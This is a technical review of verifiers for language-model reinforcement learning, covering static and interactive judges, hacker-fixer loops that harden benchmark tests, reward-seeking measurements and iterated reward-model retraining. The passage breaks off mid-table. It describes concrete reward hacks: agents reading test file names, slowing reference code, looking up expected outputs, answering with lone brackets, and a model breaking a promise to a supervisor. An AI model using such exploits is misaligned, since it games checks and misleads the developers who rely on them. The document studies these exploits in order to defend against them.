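For web pages, the team's first verifier was a model that read the source code, looked at screenshots and scored the page against a checklist. The checklists averaged about 26 items, covering areas such as function, content and layout. On 671 tasks, the verifier ranked eight generators in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.905, where 1 is a perfect match.

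It agreed with people much less often about individual pages, matching the human verdict in only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, depending on the model and prompt. The judge with the better overall ranking agreed with people less often on single comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can hide many wrong verdicts, but reinforcement learning uses the verdicts one at a time.

When the team used static judges like these to provide the reward, the generators learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without improving the finished pages.

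The team then built a judge that uses the page. A planning model reads a description of the page and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button. A browser carries them out and records what happens, and a judge model scores frames from the recording against the checklist. Planning all the actions at once takes less computation than choosing each one after seeing the result of the last, and it keeps mistakes from compounding. Training with this judge gave higher scores on test tasks, and code length stayed stable.

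The interactive judge still receives the source code, so some incentive to write code that looks impressive remains. The best outside evidence for the judge comes from using it to select training data. The team had an intermediate version of a Qwen model produce four pages per task, then trained it further on pages that the judge chose. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Some of that gain could have come from the extra training, and choosing among four pages puts much less pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning does.

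### Users as verifiers

For everyday programming help, the team used the reactions of the company's senior engineers instead of a trained reward model, which they expected a stronger generator to exploit. The reactions came from 125,528 conversations with a coding assistant, and a Qwen model labelled each reply as approving, rejecting or neutral. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% rejected the assistant's work and 3.5% approved of it, since satisfied users usually move on to the next request.

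The team then trained a model to make the approved stretches of work more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The method adds up how much training has changed the log-probability of each token in a stretch, the same quantity Razin and colleagues studied as an implicit reward. It pushes this sum above a running average for approved work and below it for rejected work. The model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the conversations equally. On an in-house benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

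Users know what they want better than any rubric can describe it, but they also miss errors. In one example from the team's labelling instructions, a user approves a function after glancing at its first line, although the function would never stop running. The team instructs the labelling model to mark such approvals as unreasonable, so the system again depends partly on a model's judgment. If better assistants make subtler mistakes, users will probably approve more of those mistakes.

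### An evaluator for whole projects

In some tasks, an agent must write an entire project from a description. Checking a project properly could take hundreds of tests, and each new design can fail in ways that prepared tests don't cover. The team had an evaluator agent turn the description into a checklist, examine the code and give an overall score. To test the evaluator, they used 104 projects that came with their own test suites, and collected up to four attempts at each from several models. The main measure, best-of-N accuracy, is how often the attempt the evaluator scored highest also did best on the project's original tests.

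Early on, the evaluator read code without running it, or tested single functions and missed that the project did not start. Sometimes it fixed the generator's bugs before scoring the code, or explained away failed tests. The team added instructions against these mistakes one version at a time, and accuracy rose from 57.9% with the first revised prompt to 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedures, and accuracy fell to 59.6%. The team think that too many rules overwhelmed the model.

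The evaluator picked the best attempt more often with the fourth prompt than with the first, but its remaining mistakes were larger. As a result, the average loss from choosing the wrong attempt, measured in the share of tests passed, did not fall; it was 0.086 with the first prompt and 0.089 with the fourth.

The team also ran the fourth prompt on four models. The last column of the table shows the quality of the attempts that each evaluator scored 8 or higher, the mark for an acceptable project.

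| Model behind the evaluator | Best-of-N accuracy | Share of tests passed by accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 61.1% |

The newer Qwen model was better than the older one at picking the best attempt, as the optimistic argument predicts, although its accuracy varied by about ten points between runs. The newer model was no better at filtering. DeepSeek V4 Pro was by far the worst at picking the best attempt, but the attempts it accepted were about as good as those the others accepted. An evaluator can therefore be good enough to filter training data and still be a poor reward for reinforcement learning, which depends on ranking attempts reliably.

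To test whether filtering helps a generator, the team had a strong in-house model write thousands of projects and score its own work. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on different selections of these projects and tested it without network access so that it could not download existing code. It scored 11.41 before training.

| Training data | Number of examples | Best score |
|---|---|---|
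| Random sample | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Chosen by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All examples | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Training on the evaluator's selection gave a score about two points higher than training on a random sample of the same size. Training on the full set gave a higher score still, but took longer. After 450 steps, the model trained on the full set scored 21.15, compared with 23.52 after 426 steps on the filtered set. The full-set model had scored 23.14 at step 300, so the score can shift by two points with no change in the data, and the benefit of filtering may be smaller or larger than it appears. Most of the improvement over the original 11.41 came from training on the strong model's work, regardless of how it was selected.

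This evaluator did not change while the generator learned. The team suggest updating the two together in future work, because an evaluator tuned on weak generators may be unable to tell good projects from very good ones. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a checker that would be easier to update. The same model does long tasks and checks them, and the checker has a library of short texts, each describing a common mistake and how to look for it. Developers could add to such a library without retraining the checker. However, the underlying model is frozen, so the generator cannot learn the checker's weaknesses.

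## Attacking test verifiers in order to repair them

Qwen's team added each shortcut to its monitor only after the generator had used it. Developers can also have another model attack the tests before training. Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated both the attacks and the repairs in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). For this to help verifiers keep pace, repairs made with today's models have to hold against stronger ones. So far they mostly hold when the stronger model can't see the tests, and mostly fail when it can.

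### How many tests a model can cheat

The team first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works at a computer's command line and a test script checks the result. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tests without solving the tasks, and did not let them read the tests. A model judge threw out any passes that were honest solutions. The agents cheated successfully on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no mistakes.

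One task was to write a script that reports disk health from diagnostic data. The test files' names showed which disks were failing, so the agent's script read the names and ignored the data. Many tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, and fixing one would have left the others exploitable.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, revised the count to 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. For the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the increase presumably comes from a different way of counting tasks. Both counts are probably too low, because they leave out weaknesses that these three models didn't find.

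### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

The repair process, called the hacker-fixer loop, uses three agents:

1. The hacker gets up to three tries to pass the tests without solving the task.
2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the tests to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes the edited tests, the edit stays. Otherwise the system discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

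The cycle runs up to ten times, stopping early if all three of the hacker's tries fail. The solver is needed because a fixer could otherwise stop every attack by writing tests that nobody can pass. None of the three agents is trained during this process, unlike critics that learn alongside a generator.

Zhong and colleagues gave the loop two advantages to compensate for its weaker model. First, its hacker can read the tests, while the stronger model that later attacks the repaired tests cannot. In one task from KernelBench, a benchmark of fast code for graphics processors, the score was a reference program's running time divided by that of the agent's program. The hacker twice slowed the reference down to raise the score, which none of 49 attacks without access to the tests did.

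Second, the fixers share general repairs through a common pool, so a repair made on one task can protect others that use the same testing code. For the KernelBench task that the researchers examined most closely, the final tests contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself.

### Repairs by a weaker model

Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, was both hacker and fixer. In the final evaluation, the attackers were the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on KernelBench only, Claude Opus 4.7. They first devised their own attacks, then used descriptions of exploits published by other teams.

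| Benchmark | Attacker | Source of the attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own ideas | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own ideas | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | Published exploits | 44% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own ideas | 39% | 17% |
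| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published exploits | 50% | 39% |

KernelBench was much easier to repair because its tasks share one verifier, which compiles the code, compares its output with the right answer and times it. Attacks on up to 100 tasks all helped to repair the same program. The 77 Terminal Bench tasks have different tests, so many repairs protect only one task. Some tasks can't be repaired by editing the tests. In one, the agent must erase a file securely, but from inside the test environment this looks the same as ordinary deletion. Also, the published Terminal Bench exploits came from people, and the researchers think some of them required creative leaps that agents still miss.

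When Zhong and colleagues removed both advantages on KernelBench, Claude's success rate with its own ideas stayed at 61%, the same as before any repairs. Access to the tests alone lowered it to 0%, and the pool alone lowered it to 6%. On Terminal Bench, using the pool without access to the tests made the published exploits work more often than before, possibly because the repairs added new exploitable code.

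The 0% figures are less reassuring than they look. The researchers collected the KernelBench attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the tests. They argue that this is fair because attackers who see neither the tests nor their results would submit the same code each time. But a generator in reinforcement learning gets a result after every attempt. If one remaining exploit works in 2% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that all 49 attacks each model made with its own ideas would miss it, while 1,000 training attempts would find it about 20 times. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended, long after the measured success rate had reached 0%.

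The repairs also made verifiers reject honest solutions. To save computation on KernelBench, the team replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. The fixer then blocked a standard way of submitting code that the reference didn't use, and the final tests rejected every honest solution from either model. The team showed the fixer one of the rejected solutions and had it relax the checks responsible. After that, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's passed, and the attacks still failed. On Terminal Bench, which had a real solver throughout, the share of Gemini's honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%.

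### When the attacker can read the tests

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and let the stronger attackers read the tests too. Many benchmarks run their tests in the same environment where the agent has been working, so the agent can tamper with the software the tests rely on. To prevent this, the researchers copied only the agent's output into a separate environment and ran the tests there. GPT-5.6 Luna then made the repairs on Terminal Bench. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did on 102 tasks.

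| | Original tests | After separation | After 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using its own ideas | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with access to the tests | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation stopped most of the published exploits, but it hardly affected an attacker that could read the tests and look for gaps in what they checked. The repairs helped more against that attacker, though nearly two-thirds of its attacks still succeeded. The contrast was sharper on KernelBench, where at most 1.9% of attacks without access to the tests succeeded after repair, compared with 44% to 81% of attacks with access, depending on the attacker. The low rates therefore depend heavily on keeping the tests secret.

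Further rounds of repair kept helping, but with diminishing returns. Opus 5's success rate with access to the tests was 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. A single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance left it at 83.3%. Repeated attacks work better because a repair can have its own weaknesses. On one task, the hacker got past several repairs in a row, each with a different method. Opus 5 then failed all three attempts on the final version, but succeeded in all three against the single repair.

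Neither team has trained a generator on the repaired tests. A generator in training would fall between the two kinds of attacker, since it usually can't read the tests but learns from thousands of results.

### Passing the tests with incomplete work

Code can also pass weak tests without any attempt to cheat. SpecBench measures this as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible tests of single features and on hidden tests that combine them. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. Zhao and colleagues report that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In their detailed analysis, the figure is 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. It therefore describes the worst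 runs, and the typical gap may grow more slowly. Code size also predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21).

In the most extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead wrote a program that looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests in a stored table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score.

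Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking. That definition is too broad, since an agent may leave features unconnected because connecting them is hard. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had some gap.

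Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. Even a large test suite can leave out a whole kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of over 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, and the standard suite had never tested whether it rejected them.

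### Why a more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit

A verifier that is a trained model has no test script to read and patch. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied both rule-based and model-based verifiers on mathematics problems with known answers. The rule-based verifiers were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, and more when the generator was stronger. The researchers therefore had a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recheck every answer the rules rejected. A generator trained with this combination averaged 58.3 on benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for one trained with the rules alone.

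They then trained the small model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But when they used it in reinforcement learning, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's judgments of the generator's answers showed no such improvement. Training then collapsed. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long gibberish, and the verifier accepted both.

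The verifier could be both more accurate and easier to exploit because accuracy and exploitability were measured on different answers. A fixed test set contains the answers that generators normally write, and almost none of those is a lone bracket, so a verifier could accept every lone bracket and still get a perfect score. But training can make a rare exploit common, as it could with the copied solutions in Qwen's tasks.

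Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a bracket, and the verifier accepts every bracket but only half of all other answers. If each round of training copies the accepted answers, the ratio of brackets to other answers doubles every round. Brackets would make up about 1% of answers after seven rounds, 9% after ten and 62% after fourteen. The exploit would be hard to notice for most of that time and then take over quickly, much like the jump in reward that Huang and colleagues saw.

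Testing a verifier on fake answers helps, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen in training. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer. Those that opened with a claim to be correct fooled the verifier 21.7% of the time before it was trained and 35.0% afterwards. The rate for gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits the generator found. The untrained verifier was easier to fool with gibberish, but no generator exploited it in the experiment. Chance probably plays a part, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the generator happens to produce it.

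Two verifiers that gave a verdict without writing their reasoning were much harder to fool. The main kinds of fake answer succeeded against them at most 1.1% of the time. Written reasoning helps a verifier follow a difficult proof, but it may also make the verdict easier to influence with a misleading answer. These were all small models from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

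### Why generators look for weaknesses

A generator can discover the bracket trick by accident, but a more capable one may work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that aims for a high grade behaves the same way as one that aims to do the task properly.

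To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain coding style, f, while users preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

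A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader against the users. The researchers also ran versions in which OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law replaced the users. To check the method, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model favored the grader more at later stages, but its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and weaker or mixed on the other two.

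The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages models to work out what the grader rewards because doing so is useful in almost any task, while a particular shortcut works in only a few. If so, repairing a test removes the reward for one shortcut, but the generator will still tend to look for others. It may also look for the tests themselves. In the evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions searched for or opened the grading code in up to a third of runs. A generator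 that finds the tests gets the same access that let Opus 5 beat most of the repaired ones.

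## Retraining the verifier against outside labels

Developers can keep training the verifier on the generator's latest outputs, with outside labels marking which are right, instead of repairing tests one exploit at a time. In small experiments this has mostly worked better than leaving the verifier unchanged, and in one of them it prevented a complete collapse. But it has not eliminated overoptimisation, and in every experiment the labels were easy to obtain and never ran out.

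### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this under controlled conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can collect people's preferences just once, before the generator starts to change. Wolf and colleagues repeated the whole process four times:

1. The current generator writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
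2. A labeller picks the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model learns to predict the labeller's choices.
4. The generator trains on the new reward model's score for 6,000 steps.

The generator had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A fixed model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The researchers also used its scores on the generator's responses to 2,000 new instructions to measure overoptimisation. They ran one variant with four random seeds and the others with eight.

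The reward model learns from each pair through a standard formula:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

R₁ and R₂ are the verifier's scores for the two responses. If R₁ is one point higher than R₂, there is a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the first response, and if it is three points higher, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labelled pairs, but the data don't directly constrain the scores of responses very different from those in the labelled pairs, which the generator may write after thousands of training steps.

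Wolf and colleagues measured how far training had moved the generator using the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely its responses had become. In the first round, the labeller's score fell below zero once this distance passed about 200. With retrained reward models, the score stayed positive even at large distances.

Fresh labels explain at least part of the improvement. In one variant, each reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 pairs, and each generator restarted from the original model. The fourth round therefore used no more labels or training steps than the first, but its results were much better.

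Most variants gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. One reason is that the labels are always for the previous generator's responses. A new reward model is accurate on responses like those it was trained on, but the generator then starts producing different ones. As it did so, the distribution of the reward model's scores eventually diverged from the labeller's again in every round.

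More rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to end the problem. The process would settle if it reached a reward model that was already as accurate as it could be on the outputs it encouraged, because retraining would then leave it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees this under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the generator's outputs. Reinforcement learning can break this condition. If two very different styles of response score 5.00 and 4.99, a tiny change in the scores can make the generator switch from one to the other.

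### What to keep from earlier rounds

By the fourth round, the researchers had four sets of labels. They compared training on the latest set, on a sample of the same size drawn from all four, and on all the labels. Using all the labels worked best from the second round onwards, which fits earlier findings that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest set, though it should have done much better if the main benefit came from remembering old mistakes. The number of labels therefore seems to matter more than their variety.

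Pooling requires no extra labelling, because all three methods collect 1,000 new pairs per round. It only requires more computation. Over four rounds, its reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 for the other methods.

The researchers also tried combining the old reward models instead of the old labels. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or using the lowest one worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

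Retraining the verifier did not reliably repair a generator that had already gone wrong. When each round continued training the previous round's generator, the labeller's average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model avoided this but discarded anything useful the generator had learned.

The 7-billion-parameter model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment can't reveal the labeller's own mistakes. The labeller was also about 17 times the size of the generator and could label any response on demand, advantages that people checking an advanced model's work don't have.

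### Updating the reward model at every step

In that experiment, the generator trained against each reward model for thousands of steps, so it had plenty of time to find weaknesses. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updated the reward model at every training step. The generators solved mathematics problems with known answers. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scored each solution between 0 and 1, using the problem and the reference answer.

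The outside labels came from a program that compares answers by fixed rules. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were right, but it also rejected 204 right ones. Its acceptances were much more reliable than its rejections. Hong and colleagues used it to pick a right solution from the generator's attempts at each problem. A second model then altered that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the program checked that the new answer didn't match. The reward model learned to score the original above the altered version, using the same formula as in the RLHF experiment.

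The table shows the average accuracy of two small generators on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Training against the frozen reward model raised the Qwen generator's reward to nearly 1 but lowered its accuracy by 16 points. Updating the reward model made a difference of 19 points for Qwen and 18 for Llama.

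However, the updated reward model beat the rule-based program alone by only half a point, a lead that might disappear in another training run. The updates kept the reward model from being harmful, but it still added little to the program that supplied its labels.

The reward model's accuracy on a standard test did not reflect this rescue. The frozen version scored 89.4%, and the updated version stayed close to 89.7% throughout training. A standard test also failed to detect the bracket exploit in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

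It's not clear why the updates worked. All the wrong examples were edited versions of right solutions, so the reward model never trained on the generator's own exploits. Regular retraining may have kept its scores tied to whether the final answer matched the reference. Alternatively, the scores may have changed too often for any one exploit to become common. Updating another reward model just as often, but on old solutions, would show whether fresh solutions were necessary.

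### Learning to judge steps from final answers

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a verifier to judge every step of a solution, although its only labels are final answers, which don't show where a solution went wrong. The generator and verifier are separate models with 7 billion parameters each. They train in alternation, with three generator training steps for each verifier training step. For every solution, the verifier writes an assessment of each step and an overall verdict. It receives one point if the overall verdict agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format.

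This reward failed at first because most early solutions were wrong. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, and the verifier quickly learned to do that. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to correct or incorrect solutions, whichever were rarer.

The generator's reward combined the answer key with the verifier's judgments of the steps in its solutions. After 200 training steps, the generator averaged 46.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0% for one trained on the answer key alone. On one of the sets, AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more problems out of 30.

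The nine-point gain shows that a trained verifier can add useful information to an answer key, but not that the verifier had to keep changing. The researchers tested that in a much smaller experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models, in which the generator had to join the last letters of the words in a list. A generator trained with a frozen verifier made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than one trained without a verifier. The generator did best when the verifier was updated too. The researchers report these results only as curves and don't state the size of the gap.

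The frozen verifier in that test failed because it was inaccurate from the beginning, not because the generator learned to exploit a good verifier. The main experiment didn't test exploitation much either. The verifier's share of the generator's training signal started at 10% and shrank to 0.1%, partly to prevent reward hacking, while the answer key supplied the rest.

Rewarding only the final verdict can also reinforce bad reasoning. In one published example, the generator had to count the integers for which an expression is a real number, and answered 1,000. The verifier rightly rejected this, but its own analysis wrongly excluded 1 and arrived at 899 instead of 901. A verdict like this still receives the full reward for correctness. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier to catch such faulty analyses, but experts first had to grade some of them.

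### Paying a critic to find real faults

Many tasks have no answer key, but people or programs can still check whether an output has a specific fault. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to name one likely fault in each output. An outside validator checked whether the fault was real. If it was, the critic earned the reward, and if not, the generator did.

The idea rests on a simple piece of logic. Let R(c) be 1 if an output passes check c and 0 if it fails. The output is fully correct only if it passes every check, which is the same as saying that

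min R(c) = 1

where the minimum is over all possible checks. A perfect critic would always choose a check that the output fails, if one existed, so a single check would be as good as running them all. Real critics are far from perfect, but they can still save a lot of work. When Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short biographies, their method used about 77,000 fact checks, while checking every claim took about 439,000. The share of claims that were true was also slightly higher, at 88.9% compared with 86.7%.

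For programming tasks, the critic writes an input it predicts the program will handle incorrectly. The validator runs the generator's program and a reference solution on that input and compares the results. In one example, a program was supposed to resize a drawing but erased it. Before training, the critic proposed resizing an empty drawing, which could not expose the bug. After training, it proposed a drawing with filled pixels.

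Freezing the critic made it less effective as the generator changed. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The generator paired with the learning critic improved more, so fewer generator errors probably don't explain the frozen critic's lower share. The frozen critic had also started to repeat small variations of its earlier tests.

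The generator improved only slightly. Its accuracy on HumanEval rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the learning critic. The benchmark has 164 problems, so the generator solved one more problem with the frozen critic and three more with the learning critic.

The results for biographies were mixed. The table shows the average number of true and false claims in eight-sentence biographies by a 4-billion-parameter model.

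| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Learning critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Learning critic, random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Wu and colleagues argue that the frozen critic's higher share is superficial, because its generator wrote fewer claims. That is a fair point, but the learning critic's generator also made about one more false claim per biography. Readers who care most about avoiding errors might prefer the frozen critic's result.

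The last row is stronger evidence for the value of outside labels. When the validator's verdicts were random, training the critic and generator together left the biographies slightly less accurate than before. Updating both models did not help without reliable information about which of the errors the critic flagged were real.

The code validator wasn't entirely independent of the generators. Its reference solutions came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was also the starting point for one of the generators. If both models made the same mistake on a task, their programs would agree and the validator would miss the error. The researchers kept only reference solutions that passed the original tests, and using GPT-4o's solutions instead barely changed the average score, from 56.6% to 56.5%. This makes shared errors less of a concern, although both sets of solutions had to pass the same imperfect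 tests.

A more basic limitation is that the validator checks only what the critic proposes. In the biography experiments, the critic and generator started from the same base model. If the critic never flags a certain kind of error, the validator won't catch it, even if it could easily confirm it. Fully checking a random sample of outputs would reveal such errors and could supply new training examples for the critic.

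### When a verifier needs fresh data

Retraining costs less if an older verifier still works on a newer generator's outputs. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested this with code verifiers. Each verifier had to pick the one program out of two to five that passed every test, without running any of them. During training, the programs came from models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and the wrong ones passed at most half of the tests.

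The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They took programs from models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, used wrong programs that passed 70–90% of the tests, or added misleading comments, such as a claim that a wrong program was the official solution. The table shows how often the best-trained verifier of each size chose correctly. Random guessing would be right about 32% of the time.

| Programs to judge | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 14B verifier |
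|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| From stronger generators | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Wrong ones nearly right | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| With misleading comments | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

Stronger generators reduced the verifier's accuracy by only about 5 points on average across the training methods, while nearly correct programs reduced it by about 14. The first result is encouraging because it means a verifier can judge code from models several times its size without having seen their work before. But the researchers kept the wrong programs equally bad when they switched to stronger generators. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators tend to make subtler mistakes, so in practice both changes would usually happen together. Developers should therefore pay more attention to how close the generator's mistakes are to being right than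 to its general ability.

Fresh examples may not be enough to solve this problem. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers on a mixture that included stronger generators, nearly correct programs and misleading comments. Scores rose only slightly for most training methods. A verifier this small may be unable to distinguish such similar programs, whatever it trains on. The researchers did not repeat the test with larger verifiers, which might learn more from the mixture.

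The study also compared two ways of training a verifier on the same labelled programs. The verifier learned either from its own latest judgments or from a fixed collection of judgments that models had written beforehand. Averaged over the four tests, using the verifier's own latest judgments did better by 23 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, 9 points for the 7-billion one and 7 points for the 14-billion one. This suggests that larger verifiers lose less by learning from stored judgments, which takes less computation. Because both methods used the same programs, the results don't show whether larger verifiers can do without new code when the generator changes.

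No generator was trained against any of these verifiers, because that would have cost too much. The misleading comments were a fixed set of tricks, while a generator in training can keep producing new ones until one works. A verifier could do well on all four tests and still fail the way Cooper's frozen reward model did.

### What the small experiments say about frontier training

Retraining the verifier on accurate outside labels will probably help with larger models too, because a generator that changes during training can produce outputs its verifier has never seen, whatever the size of either model. Larger verifiers may need less of this help, since the 160-million-parameter reward models held up better than the 70-million ones, and Aletheia's largest verifier was the most accurate on every test.

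The size of the benefit is much harder to predict. Freezing the verifier was disastrous in Cooper, but in RLAC it was slightly worse than retraining, or arguably better. The right update schedule is also uncertain. A small generator may need many attempts to find an exploit, but a frontier model that works out what its grader rewards, as later versions of o3 seemed to do, could find one much sooner. Restarting the generator after each round was the safest choice in the RLHF experiment, but it would be very expensive for a frontier model.

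The biggest difference is the supply of labels. Answer keys and executable tests can still provide labels for many frontier tasks, and these methods are most likely to work on those tasks. Difficult proofs and research take much longer to judge. At the pace of the mathematicians who graded proofs for Pandit and colleagues, labelling 1,000 pairs would take over 5,000 hours for every round of retraining. This is one reason to replace experts with automatic labels, as DeepSeek did in its last two rounds. Asking experts to check only one specific fault identified by a critic, as in RLAC, could also save time if the critic finds the important faults.

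Labellers will also miss some errors. Suppose that 90 of every 100 faulty outputs have a fault that the labellers can see, and the other 10 have one that they can't. If each round of retraining removes half of the visible faults but none of the others, only about 6 visible faults remain after four rounds. The labellers would see a 94% drop in faults, but the true drop would be 84%. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining faults would be invisible to the labellers, and further rounds with the same labellers would not remove them. If those faults made outputs look better to the labellers, training would make them more common.

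## Improving generator and verifier together without outside labels

When a task has no answer key, no validator and too little expert time for labeling, a model can train on labels it produces itself. This has worked surprisingly well on mathematics problems, because a model can sometimes find a flaw in an answer that it often gives. But the process can't correct an error the model makes both when answering and when checking, and training can make such errors more common.

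### Training on the majority answer

The simplest method, which uses no verifier, has the model answer each question many times and takes the most common answer as the label. Reinforcement learning then rewards every attempt that matches the label. A well-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL).

A wrong label still produces some correct rewards, because an attempt that reaches a different wrong answer gets no reward. Researchers therefore track both label accuracy, the share of questions whose majority answer is right, and reward accuracy, the share of attempts that are rewarded correctly.

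Suppose the right answer to a question is 33. At first 20% of the model's attempts reach it, 30% give 35, and the other 50% are scattered over many other wrong answers. The label is therefore 35. If each round of training doubles the ratio of the majority answer to every other answer, this happens:

| Rounds of training | Attempts answering 35 (wrong) | Attempts answering 33 (right) | Reward accuracy | Chance that 16 attempts include 33 |
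|---|---|---|---|---|
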